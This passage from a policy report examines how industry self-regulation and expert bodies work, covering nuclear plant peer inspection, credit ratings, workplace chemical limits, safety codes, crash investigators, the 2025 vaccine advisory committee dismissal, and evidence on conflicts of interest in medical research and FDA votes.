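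Liability to the public gives companies another reason to watch each other. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner has to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers. The nuclear blogger Jack Devanney argues that owners realised only after Three Mile Island that they were insuring one another. A company that tolerates a careless competitor may have to pay for that competitor's accident, which reverses the usual problem of concentrated gains and scattered losses. However, shared liability cannot be the whole explanation, because it existed before 1979 without prompting anyone to create INPO.

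The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on more than 100 interviews to explain the industry's change. He found self-regulation surprisingly successful and treated INPO as a powerful force behind it. But the industry also had a public regulator throughout, the NRC, which can fine a company or close its plant. INPO must make sure the NRC learns of any violation that a company fails to report.

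The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO relied on the NRC. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including workers asleep on duty. They returned, held meetings and sent increasingly severe letters. This peer pressure failed for more than two years, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan to reopen it. INPO's criticism helped to remove several executives in 1988 whom the NRC might have left in place.

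Both organisations failed at Davis-Besse. In March 2002 workers found that leaking coolant had eaten deeply into the lid of the reactor vessel. GAO called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island, and noted that the NRC had let the plant delay an inspection. According to *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum, 2016), the NRC announced that the plant was among the country's top performers on the same day it reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety margins. An NRC task force blamed the plant, the industry and the NRC itself for not properly reviewing earlier operating experience.

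Since 2021, INPO has given lighter visits, with a basic team of four, to plants that appear to perform well, and has concentrated on weaker ones. This is an efficient use of inspectors if the ratings are right, but the failure at Davis-Besse shows that a dangerous plant can have an excellent rating.

### How quickly INPO responds

INPO requires companies to share an initial report of the most urgent events within six INPO business days. It then decides whether to warn the whole industry. Warnings at its two highest levels contain recommendations that every member must follow, and inspectors check the results. INPO can therefore change a requirement without waiting for the next edition of a general standard.

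The dates of its special inspection programmes show how quickly it has acted in practice.

| Problem | When it appeared | INPO's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaks and ruptures in steam generator tubes | 1980s | Inspections from 1996 |
| Failures of main generators | Doubled from 1999 to 2003 | Inspections from 2004 |
| Corrosion from leaking coolant | Found at Davis-Besse in 2002 | Inspections from 2003 |
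| Mistakes in basic reactor operation | Trend identified in autumn 2016 | More than 20 visits in 2017 and 2018 |

The first row is somewhat unfair to INPO, because the industry had already issued guidance on steam generators through a research institute and did not ask INPO to check it until 1995. Still, the problem persisted for years before INPO inspected for it specifically. INPO's later responses were faster, usually coming within about a year of a visible trend or accident. These response times do not include how long a problem existed before anyone recognised it, and late recognition was the failure at Davis-Besse.

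American reactors have become more reliable since 1979, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reports that workers' collective radiation dose is near its lowest level ever. INPO probably deserves some of the credit. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also strengthened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners earn more from a plant that rarely shuts down, so nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without INPO.

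### Credit ratings, where the customer chose the judge

Companies and banks that sell bonds pay agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate the risk that the bonds will not be repaid. Investors paid for the ratings until the early 1970s. Nguyen and colleagues consider the newer arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies paying their own evaluators, and say it undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

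Before the 2008 financial crisis, investment banks bundled home loans into securities and needed high ratings to sell them. A bank could show a planned security to several rating agencies and hire the one that offered the most favourable rating. The theory of certifier choice predicts that this arrangement leads to lenient ratings. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities backed by risky mortgages, and later downgraded most of those they had rated highest in 2006. The losses fell mainly on investors, and eventually on taxpayers and people who lost their jobs.

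Both payment by issuers and flaws in the agencies' models contributed to the inaccurate ratings of mortgage securities. The models greatly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, a mistake an honest analyst could have made. Ratings of ordinary company bonds held up much better, although issuers paid for those too. One likely reason is that thousands of companies issued bonds, so losing one client mattered little, whereas a few banks supplied most of the mortgage securities and could move a large share of an agency's business to a competitor. Mortgage securities were also newer and harder to assess, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from reliance on a few clients and how much from the difficulty of rating them.

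### Which conditions matter

The four cases differ on several conditions at once.

| Body | Can a company leave? | Public authority | Who else loses if oversight fails | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FINRA | Only by giving up the business | SEC | Mainly investors | About 3,200 firms |
| FASB | Only by leaving public markets | SEC | Mainly investors | Listed companies above a minimum size |
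| INPO | Yes, but insurance would be hard to get | NRC | The public and all other operators | 22 members |
| Rating agencies before 2008 | Yes, by hiring another agency | SEC, with little authority until 2007 | Mainly investors | A few banks, for mortgage securities |

The evidence is clearest for compulsory membership. In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess much of their own risk. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed, and called it "fundamentally flawed". Because banks could leave at any time, they had little to fear from supervisors who asked difficult questions. Leaving is harder for FINRA's members, and it would have serious consequences for INPO's.

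A public authority matters because peers may be unwilling or unable to impose a severe penalty. American power companies persuaded the government to accept a voluntary plan for managing toxic coal ash instead of regulation. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste. But regulators can fail too. The SEC missed Madoff's fraud and encouraged FASB to retreat, and the NRC misjudged Davis-Besse. If the private body and the regulator rely on the same information, they can easily make the same mistake.

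When many companies fund a body, no single one can threaten its budget, but they can still lobby together, as companies did against FASB in 1994. A body with few funders can also be demanding, as INPO is. Its members tolerate harsh inspections because a rival's accident could cost them a fortune. If a few companies fund a body and outsiders bear most of the harm from accidents, those companies have much less reason to punish one another.

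Shared liability is therefore the hardest part of INPO to copy. Founders can write compulsory dues and seats for public members into a charter, but companies will pay for each other's accidents only if they agree to a mutual insurance scheme or a legislature imposes one.

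## Workplace limits, safety codes, accident investigators and vaccine advisers

Unlike nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers had little reason to want strict safety rules for their whole industry. If a worker at one company developed cancer, its competitors lost nothing, but a tighter limit would raise costs for every company. Yet the United States and many other countries took their workplace limits from a private committee that relied heavily on these companies' scientists.

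### Chemical limits written with the manufacturers

Despite its name, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a voluntary association with no formal ties to the government. In 1946 one of its committees began publishing annual lists of threshold limit values. These are the concentrations in air that it believes nearly all workers can breathe day after day without harm.

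The committee announces its intended changes, invites comments and then adopts a new list. In the 1970s it assigned one person to review the evidence on each chemical. Members worked unpaid, and by the mid-1980s the committee's annual budget was $30,000, most of it spent on travel and hotels.

*Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) examined the evidence behind the 1986 list. Of its nearly 600 limits, 104 relied heavily on unpublished information from companies, and 15 of those relied on nothing else. Castleman and Ziem could find written copies of less than half of this material. The committee's former chairman, Herbert Stokinger, admitted that companies had given him some of it by telephone.

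A toxicologist from Dow Chemical began working with the committee in 1970, and others from Dow and DuPont followed. ACGIH listed them as consultants and said they did not vote. But the committee put them in charge of reviewing the evidence on their own employers' products, and it had no rule against this.

In 1961, for example, Theodore Torkelson of Dow published animal tests showing that vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, had effects at 100 parts per million (ppm), and he recommended a limit of 50 ppm. A few years later the committee proposed lowering its limit from 500 ppm to 50 ppm. Stokinger then met 50 company representatives in Pittsburgh, who told him that the proposed limit might be too low. The committee postponed the change after Torkelson himself suggested waiting for more experience, and in 1971 it lowered the limit only to 200 ppm.

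In 1974 the public learned that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer. The new federal workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), imposed a limit of 1 ppm the same year. The industry met that limit and soon resumed growing. Three years later, the committee adopted a looser limit of 5 ppm.

By 1987 OSHA had stricter limits than the committee for several of the best-known workplace poisons:

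| Substance | OSHA's limit | Committee's limit in 1987 | How many times looser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vinyl chloride | 1 ppm (1974) | 5 ppm | 5 |
| Lead, in air | 0.05 mg per cubic metre (1978) | 0.15 mg | 3 |
| Commonest form of asbestos | 0.2 fibres per cubic centimetre (1986) | 2 fibres | 10 |
| Benzene | 1 ppm (1987) | 10 ppm | 10 |

Castleman and Ziem chose these substances for their importance and for what they revealed about the committee, so the table does not represent the whole list. For many less notorious chemicals, the committee's limits were stricter than OSHA's.

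The committee could also weaken protections quickly. In January 1968 it was considering lowering the limits for two lead compounds added to petrol. On 1 April a DuPont employee reported that workers exposed to more than the existing limits had acceptable levels of lead in their urine. Over the next two days the committee met and decided to raise both limits, doubling one of them.

ACGIH had a reason not to exclude the companies: they had most of the evidence, and no federal agency inspected general industry until 1971. Stokinger called the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances "pathetic", but a committee without industry contacts would have known even less. Theory predicts that excluding insiders does harm in this situation.

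The insiders were nevertheless selective about the data they shared. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote a 1966 DuPont memo that stressed reporting data where the company thought a limit was too low. Hervey Elkins, a state official who had long served on the committee, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits "much above the action levels used in their own plants". The committee could have asked companies for those internal limits and the data behind them. It could also have given each chemical to a reviewer whose employer did not sell it.

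### Did the limits protect workers?

In 1988, Stokinger defended the committee's record, saying that in more than 40 years no serious health effects had occurred where employers kept exposures within the limits. Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested that kind of claim by reading the studies the committee had cited. They selected those that recorded both how much of a chemical people had breathed and how many became ill or uncomfortable.

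Among people exposed at or below the 1976 limits, 17% had suffered an adverse effect, as had 14% of those exposed at or below the 1986 limits. These rates are hard to reconcile with the committee's promise, in its definition, to protect "nearly all" workers.

Roach and Rappaport also found that the limits closely tracked the exposures measured in the studies, especially in 1986. They concluded that the committee had set many limits at whatever level industry could already achieve.

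The percentages are the more damaging finding because the committee had offered these studies as support for its limits. They don't give the rate of illness among American workers, since half the groups had about ten people or fewer and many of the effects were irritation of the eyes or throat. The match with measured exposures is weaker evidence, because it could arise innocently if factories adjusted their ventilation to meet the limits and researchers then studied those factories.

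### A revised list and a frozen law

The law that created OSHA in 1970 let it adopt existing standards quickly during its first two years. OSHA adopted nearly all of the committee's 1968 list, so several hundred recommendations became binding about three years after publication. The committee kept revising its list every year, but the legal limits did not change.

OSHA tried to catch up in 1989 with a single rule that set new or stricter limits for 376 substances, based mainly on the committee's latest list. It relied so heavily on that list that it left out 42 substances for which a federal research institute had recommended limits, solely because the committee had no limits for them.

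Companies and trade unions both challenged the rule, and in 1992 a federal appeals court struck it down. The court held that OSHA had to show, for each substance, that existing exposures posed a significant risk and that industry could meet the new limit. This was reasonable, since the evidence for some of the committee's limits was thin. But the ruling restored the older limits, which were usually based on no better evidence, and most of them are still in force.

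OSHA can replace workplace limits one at a time, but GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a safety or health standard between 1981 and 2010. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. Experts and officials blamed added procedures, changing priorities and demanding standards of judicial review. A quarter of the standards took at least ten years, and OSHA needed about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. The number of standards OSHA issued also fell, from 47 in the 1980s and 1990s to 11 over the following decade or so, a senator said at a hearing described in Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*.

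Silica, a dust that scars the lungs of miners and builders, was one of the slowest cases. Government scientists recommended a stricter limit in 1974, but OSHA did not issue the rule until 2016. OSHA had estimated that a stricter limit would prevent 60 deaths a year. Using that figure, a witness told the Senate HELP Committee that delay until 2015 would lead to nearly 2,500 deaths.

A legislature could keep the law from being tied to an outdated list by giving legal force to whichever edition is current. With ACGIH's limits, however, that would have let a private committee make law while Dow and DuPont staff on the committee reviewed their own companies' products. Automatic adoption is safer if the recommending body has strong membership rules and a public authority can block a bad change within a fixed time.

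### From boiler explosions to a common code

In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. At the time, American boilers were exploding hundreds of times a year. In 1907 Massachusetts created a board to write boiler rules, and Ohio issued its own rules in 1911.

Manufacturers had a commercial reason to want a common safety code, because a boiler built to one state's rules might be illegal in the next. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write one. The committee circulated drafts, held hearings at which manufacturers objected to parts of the text, and completed the 1914 edition, which ASME published in 1915.

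The engineers took four years to write the code and finished it nearly ten years after the Brockton explosion. It was binding only in states that adopted it. In 1919 the states' chief inspectors formed a national board so that one state could rely on another's inspections. Insurers also supplied inspectors, who had good reason to be careful because their employers paid for the damage when a boiler exploded.

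Boiler explosions became rare over the following decades, even as engineers raised steam pressures. The code probably caused much of this decline, but steel and welding also improved, and many factories replaced their own steam engines with electric motors.

ASME now publishes a new edition of the code every two years. Between editions, its committees can issue a "code case", typically to permit a new material or method that the code doesn't cover. This helps manufacturers adopt it without waiting for the next edition. A body facing new dangers also needs a quick way to make its rules stricter.

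### Two speeds for fire codes

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private American organisation, revises most of its codes every three to five years and can amend them sooner in an emergency.

| Step | Ordinary revision | Emergency amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | Anyone can propose a change before a closing date | Anyone can propose one at any time, with a committee member's support |
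| Committee vote | Two-thirds must approve each change in a first draft | Three-quarters must agree both that the change is sound and that it is urgent |
| Public comment | The committee considers comments and votes on a second draft | The public comments on the proposed text |
| Wider membership | NFPA members can vote on disputed points at a meeting | No vote |
| Final decision | A council hears appeals and issues the new edition | The same council hears appeals and issues the amendment |
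| Usual time | About two years | A few months |

An emergency amendment lasts only until the next edition. NFPA automatically treats it as a proposal for that edition, so it has to get through the full procedure to become permanent. This is a sensible safeguard against hasty mistakes, because nobody has to campaign for a second look. The higher voting threshold also makes the shortcut harder to abuse, but easier for a minority to block.

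In February 2003 fireworks ignited foam on the walls of the Station, a nightclub in Rhode Island, and 100 people died. That summer NFPA issued emergency amendments requiring sprinklers in all new nightclubs and in existing ones that held more than 100 people. The amendments took effect within six months of the fire, whereas ordinary revision would have delayed the change until the 2006 edition.

This quick response did not protect people everywhere, because a state or city usually adopts a particular edition of a code, and later amendments may have no legal force there until officials act again. Legislators can also delete a requirement. The 2009 edition of the main American housing code, published by a different organisation, required sprinklers in new houses. Home builders campaigned against the cost, and only California and Maryland adopted the requirement statewide.

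About 6,500 civilians died in American fires in 1980, compared with fewer than 4,000 a year in the early 2020s. Safety codes contributed to the decline, but so did cheap smoke alarms and less smoking.

An emergency procedure suits fires and boiler explosions because the damage is obvious and investigators can usually find the cause within months. A chemical that causes cancer after 20 years may never produce an event that persuades three-quarters of a committee to act urgently. A fixed date by which the committee must review the evidence again is more useful for slow harms like this.

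### Crash investigators who can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. Congress created it in 1967 within the Department of Transportation, then made it fully separate in 1975. Investigators often have to criticise the department's regulators, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Congress concluded that they could not do so properly from inside the department.

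The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three can belong to the same party. Congress funds the board, so airlines cannot cut the board's budget.

The board handles industry experts more carefully than the hygienists did. It invites airlines, manufacturers and unions to help gather facts, since the company that built an aircraft knows it best. They can submit their own conclusions but take no part in the board's analysis or its decision about the cause. In 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to information from an open investigation after the company discussed the investigation with journalists. Federal law entitles the board to the evidence, so it could punish Boeing without losing its own access.

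After an investigation, the board sends recommendations to whoever could prevent a similar accident. It cannot force anyone to follow them, but the transport secretary must reply within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt each recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and explaining any refusal. The board publishes the replies and grades them as acceptable or unacceptable. In 1990 it began publishing a "Most Wanted List" of improvements, many based on recommendations that were still open.

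The board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations and reports that recipients have acted acceptably on over 80% of them. This is impressive for advice without legal force, but the board grades the responses itself, and it counts a new checklist the same as a device that every railway must install. It can also count a recommendation as a success after decades of delay.

In 1988 a fire broke out in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet, which landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended fire detection and extinguishing systems for that type of hold. The FAA replied that the benefits did not justify the cost, and in 1993 the board closed the recommendation and classified the FAA's response as unacceptable. In May 1996 a fire in the same type of hold brought down a ValuJet flight in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA ordered the systems in 1998 and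 gave airlines three years to fit them.

Railways took even longer. After a collision in 1969, the board called for automatic controls that would stop a train if its driver missed a signal. Congress did not require them until 2008, weeks after a commuter train and a freight train collided near Los Angeles and killed 25 people. Railways finished installing the system at the end of 2020. By the board's count, the system could have prevented more than 150 accidents that killed about 300 people. Suitable technology did not exist in 1969, so some of the 51-year delay was unavoidable, but the system was on the Most Wanted List for 18 years before Congress acted.

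Unlike the board, the FAA has to weigh the cost of recommendations, so some of its refusals may be correct. Money spent on one rare hazard cannot be used to reduce another. The duty to reply is useful even then, because it puts the regulator's reasoning on record. After the ValuJet crash, anyone could see who had rejected the recommendation and why.

The process can also work quickly. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The board issued urgent recommendations 41 days later to keep helicopters away when planes were using certain runways, and the transport secretary accepted them the same day. But official data from the previous three years already showed 85 close calls between helicopters and planes near the airport. An accident investigator usually starts after harm has happened, so some other body has to watch for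 warning signs.

Separation from the department has not fully protected the board from the White House. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, although the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Brown challenged the dismissal in court.

### Seventeen vaccine advisers dismissed at once

The government's vaccine advisers had less protection. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Members serve terms of up to four years, but the health secretary appoints them and no law specifies his grounds for removing them.

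In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine advisory committee. He cited their financial ties to drug companies, according to tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*. Such ties can be a problem, but the committee already required members to declare them and to abstain from votes those ties affected. Kennedy could instead have tightened those rules or removed individual members.

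The new members soon voted to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns and on COVID-19 vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC itself cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children by about a third.

New evidence does not seem to explain these changes. The Vaccine Integrity Project at the University of Minnesota, working with the American Medical Association, reviewed the latest research on flu, COVID-19 and RSV (a virus that attacks the lungs) and found it consistent with earlier studies, according to PhillyVoice's *Who should get flu, COVID or RSV shots this fall?* (2026). The review did not cover hepatitis B. Still, the timing fits the prediction that the advice of members without protection shifts when governments change.

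### The committee in court

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving, suspended the committee's votes under Kennedy and blocked the CDC's January changes. The law requires such committees to have balanced membership, and Murphy found that Kennedy had instead chosen "distinctly unqualified" people, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026).

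The government appealed only the block on the 13 appointees. At the hearing on 6 October, its lawyer argued that the order prevented the committee from meeting because the court might also block any new members. One appeals judge said Murphy had not explained why he had the authority to block the appointments. The appeals court did not rule that day. The attorneys general of 14 states had started a similar case in February, and New York later joined it, according to tdefender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*.

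Kennedy's defenders can reasonably cite precedent. Malone and Malone note in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that the Biden administration replaced two of the EPA's scientific panels in 2021, that a court rejected a challenge to this, and that the Trump administration replaced the panels again in 2025. Robert Malone has a stake in the argument, because Kennedy appointed him to the vaccine committee. But the precedents suggest that the weakness extends beyond that committee, since terms of office offer experts little protection if each new government can replace them.

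The lawsuit has also shown a drawback of relying on courts to protect a committee. Murphy's order stopped changes that he considered unlawful, but it left nobody to issue new advice. The committee last met in December 2025. It has since cancelled three meetings, and the next is due in late February 2027, according to Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*.

### Who replaced the committee's advice

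In September, four medical societies, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, published their own vaccine recommendations for the 2026–27 season to fill what *Leading medical groups release flu, COVID vaccine recommendations as CDC guidance lags* (Landi, 2026) called a gap in federal guidance. Their advice changed little from previous years. It differs from the CDC's mostly on COVID-19, according to TechTarget's *Medical groups continue to diverge from CDC on fall vaccine schedule*. The societies recommend a COVID-19 vaccine for every adult, while some CDC documents leave the choice to patients under 65 and their doctors.

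California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance in 2025 to issue joint vaccine advice. Other states changed their insurance laws, and by December 2025 eight states required insurers to cover more vaccines than federal law requires, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. But state laws do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover about two-thirds of people with insurance through work.

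Insurers' decisions were probably more important, because federal law requires most private health plans to cover vaccines the committee recommends at no charge to the patient. Many insurers kept to an older list. PolitiFact's *How court ruling on vaccine policy affects insurance* reports that Blue Cross Blue Shield promised to cover, through 2026, everything the committee had recommended by 1 January 2025. The insurers' trade association made a similar pledge and later extended it to the end of 2027. For childhood vaccines, UnitedHealthcare also accepts recommendations from three medical societies, so those societies now do part of the committee's job.

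OSHA's frozen list left workers with outdated limits, but insurers protected patients by freezing their lists against changes that most medical societies opposed. However, a frozen list doesn't include new products. In August 2026 regulators approved Moderna's flu vaccine, the first to use mRNA, for people aged 50 and over. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, covers it because Congress wrote flu vaccines into the law. Private insurers do not have to, and one 63-year-old man with asthma paid 40 dollars for it, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*.

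For calendar-year health plans, a recommendation in December 2026 could make coverage compulsory from January 2028, but a recommendation a month later might delay the requirement until January 2029. The committee's next scheduled meeting falls after that cut-off, so many patients under 65 may have to wait more than two years from the vaccine's approval for guaranteed free access.

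## Measured effects of funding, conflicts of interest and review intervals

Kennedy cited financial ties to drug companies when he dismissed the vaccine committee. Researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence on medicine since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, and one 2017 review drew on comparisons of more than 8,000 trials. Clinical trials are well suited to measuring this influence because most reports name the funder, and trials of similar treatments are often alike enough to compare. Standards committees offer far less data, so the best estimates of money's influence come from studies of drugs and medical devices.

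### Trials that the manufacturer paid for

The 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, pooled 75 papers and was published by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. Industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.17 to 1.37. At that ratio, if 60 out of 100 independent trials found that a product worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

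Careless methods do not seem to explain the gap. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on randomisation, follow-up and complete reporting of outcomes, and they did better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who had received which treatment. However, their conclusions were less likely to agree with their results (0.83 times as likely, 0.70 to 0.98).

A company can get a favorable result from a well-run trial by testing its drug against a weak rival. It can also sponsor trials mainly of drugs that it has good reason to think will work, which would produce favorable results without any bias. Cochrane concluded that an industry bias exists, but rated the evidence on studies' conclusions as low quality. For findings about a product's harms, the ratio was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93. This interval is too wide to show whether sponsorship affects those findings,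 which limits the review's use for safety advice.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides newer figures for 409 trials with industry funding. Of the trials that industry alone paid for, 92% favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding, which makes them 1.15 times as likely to do so. The odds ratio of 2.9 (1.5 to 5.4) is much larger than Cochrane's figures because it compares odds of nearly 12 to 1 with odds of 4 to 1, rather than comparing proportions. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so both percentages are likely to be higher than in trials generally.

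Some studies find no significant effect. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covered 67 trials of bacteria and related ingredients added to infant formula, and found no significant link between funding and conclusions. But 32 of the 40 industry-sponsored trials were positive, compared with 7 of the 11 that declared other funding. The ratio of these two rates is 1.26, close to Cochrane's, so the result is consistent with an effect of the usual size that the sample was too small to detect.

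### Ties among the people who write advice

A standards body mostly interprets other people's research, so studies of guideline authors and committee members are more relevant to it than studies of trials. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (2020) compared documents by authors with and without financial conflicts of interest. In its results, a ratio above 1 means that documents by conflicted authors recommended the product more often.

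| Type of document | Number compared | Ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Reviews of the literature | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |

All four intervals include 1, so no single type of document shows a clear effect. Combining the four estimates gives 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44), although Cochrane had not planned that calculation. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites the interval for guidelines as a reason to call the influence of conflicts uncertain. That is fair for guidelines alone, but it would be surprising for all four estimates to be above 1 if conflicts made no difference.

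Confounding is a bigger problem, because 15 of the 21 studies in the review compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as covering different drugs. For example, the maker of an excellent drug may consult many experts who later sit on the committee that recommends it. The committee would then have more ties to the maker and a better reason to recommend the drug.

Hidden ties could bias the estimates in the other direction, because if researchers count conflicted authors as independent, the two groups will look more alike than they are. Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues (2013), in *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, checked 254 Danish guideline authors against an official register and found that 53% had conflicts. The conflicted authors had worked on 43 of the 45 guidelines, which left only two independent guidelines for comparison.

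Besides money, the professions of a guideline's authors may also bias its recommendations. Cochrane found one study comparing breast cancer screening guidelines with and without radiologists among their authors. Those with radiologists were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine screening, but the study covered only 12 guidelines and the confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 4.77. This is weak evidence that members of a profession tend to favour its assumptions, as critics suspect of the radiation commission.

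Members with financial conflicts can also be stricter than their colleagues. *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict* reports the votes of 26 people on a Japanese gout guideline. On one question, all eight members with conflicts opposed drug treatment, while two of the 18 without conflicts supported it. Eight people are too few to show much about experts in general, but the example is a reason not to guess a member's vote from a disclosure form.

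### Votes on American drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether to approve new drugs and records each member's vote. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. It compared members who had financial ties to the drug's sponsor with members who had no ties to any affected company.

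The intervals below are approximate and were calculated from the published p-values. The last column shows what each odds ratio would mean if 70% of members without ties voted for the sponsor.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% interval | Share voting for the sponsor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 1.0 to 2.1 | 78% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 73% |
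| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 1.6 to 15 | 92% |

Members who worked with several companies showed no clear bias, perhaps because a person with many clients has less to fear from offending one of them. The same may have been true of rating agencies when they rated ordinary company bonds. A standards body might therefore prefer experts who have worked across an industry to those who depend on one company. But the first two confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

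Joseph Golec and James Cooper argued that conflicts of interest rarely change a committee's overall decision. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports that committees with conflicted members approved 70.0% of drugs and committees without them approved 69.1%. Committees with conflicted members produced only 42% of the approvals that surprised the stock market, although they made up most of the sample.

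Both comparisons are less reassuring than they look. Some of those conflicts, such as ties to a competitor, would push a member against the drug. Where the conflicts favoured the drug, committees approved 80% of applications. That is 1.16 times the rate of committees without conflicts, a ratio close to Cochrane's. But the FDA then approved 90% of the drugs in that group, so they may have been better drugs. The stock market test is even weaker, because investors who knew about members' ties would already have expected a favourable vote.

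An earlier study, from 2006, found that each additional member with a conflict of interest made a committee about 10% more likely to favour the drug. One of its authors, who now works for the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, still described the relationship as "small" in testimony to the FDA (CSPI (2024)).

But small effects on individual members can add up. Suppose a committee has 11 voting members, as the FDA's opioid committees do, and each is equally likely to vote either way. The drug then has a 50% chance of winning a majority. If five members have ties that raise their chance of voting yes to 60%, as an odds ratio of 1.49 implies, the drug's chance rises to 62%. When the evidence strongly favors one side, the same ties would rarely change the result.

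### Did the money change the vote?

A drug company looking for paid advisers will probably approach scientists who already like its drug. If they later vote to approve it, they are expressing an opinion they held before they were paid. Expertise can also explain both a scientist's financial ties and their vote. The Searle Civil Justice Institute points out that the qualifications that make experts attractive to a committee often lead to financial ties with drug companies.

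The advisory board result is especially open to this explanation, since companies choose who sits on their boards. A better test would compare the same people's votes before and after they formed a tie to a company, or their votes on products from companies that did and did not pay them. These tests would still be imperfect, because a person's opinion of a drug might change first and lead the company to pay them.

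The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If payments change opinions, a standards body can ask its members to give up the payments. If companies pay people who already agree with them, giving up the money won't change those people's opinions, and the body needs to recruit members with a wider range of views. In both cases, a panel whose members mostly have ties to one developer is likely to favour that developer more than a panel of other experts would. The body could reduce that risk without knowing the cause.

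Requiring most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts does not reliably produce such a committee. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* identified 41 organisations with this requirement, 25 of which had issued a guideline for which most committee members disclosed ties to companies.

Committee members who represent the public can also have ties to industry. FDA committees include a consumer representative and usually a patient representative, who seldom have direct ties to drug companies. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) examined indirect ties, through the charities and campaign groups these people helped to run. At 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in a group that took money from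 drug companies, and at 11% the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. These figures are probably too low, because groups do not always publish their donors. Kanter and Mankowitz did not measure whether the ties affected votes.

The FDA recuses few advisory committee members for conflicts of interest. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the FDA invited an average of 29 members to each of 17 meetings on opioids and recused members 15 times, or for about 3% of invitations. More than 13 years after a law required it, the FDA had not finished its guidance on how it decides who has a financial conflict. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the rate is low because the FDA selects members carefully or because its test is lenient.

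### What commercial interest did to the speed of internet standards

The best measurement of how commercial interest affects a committee's speed comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards the internet runs on. Academics and government researchers dominated it in its early years. The share of participants from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001, and the committees slowed down.

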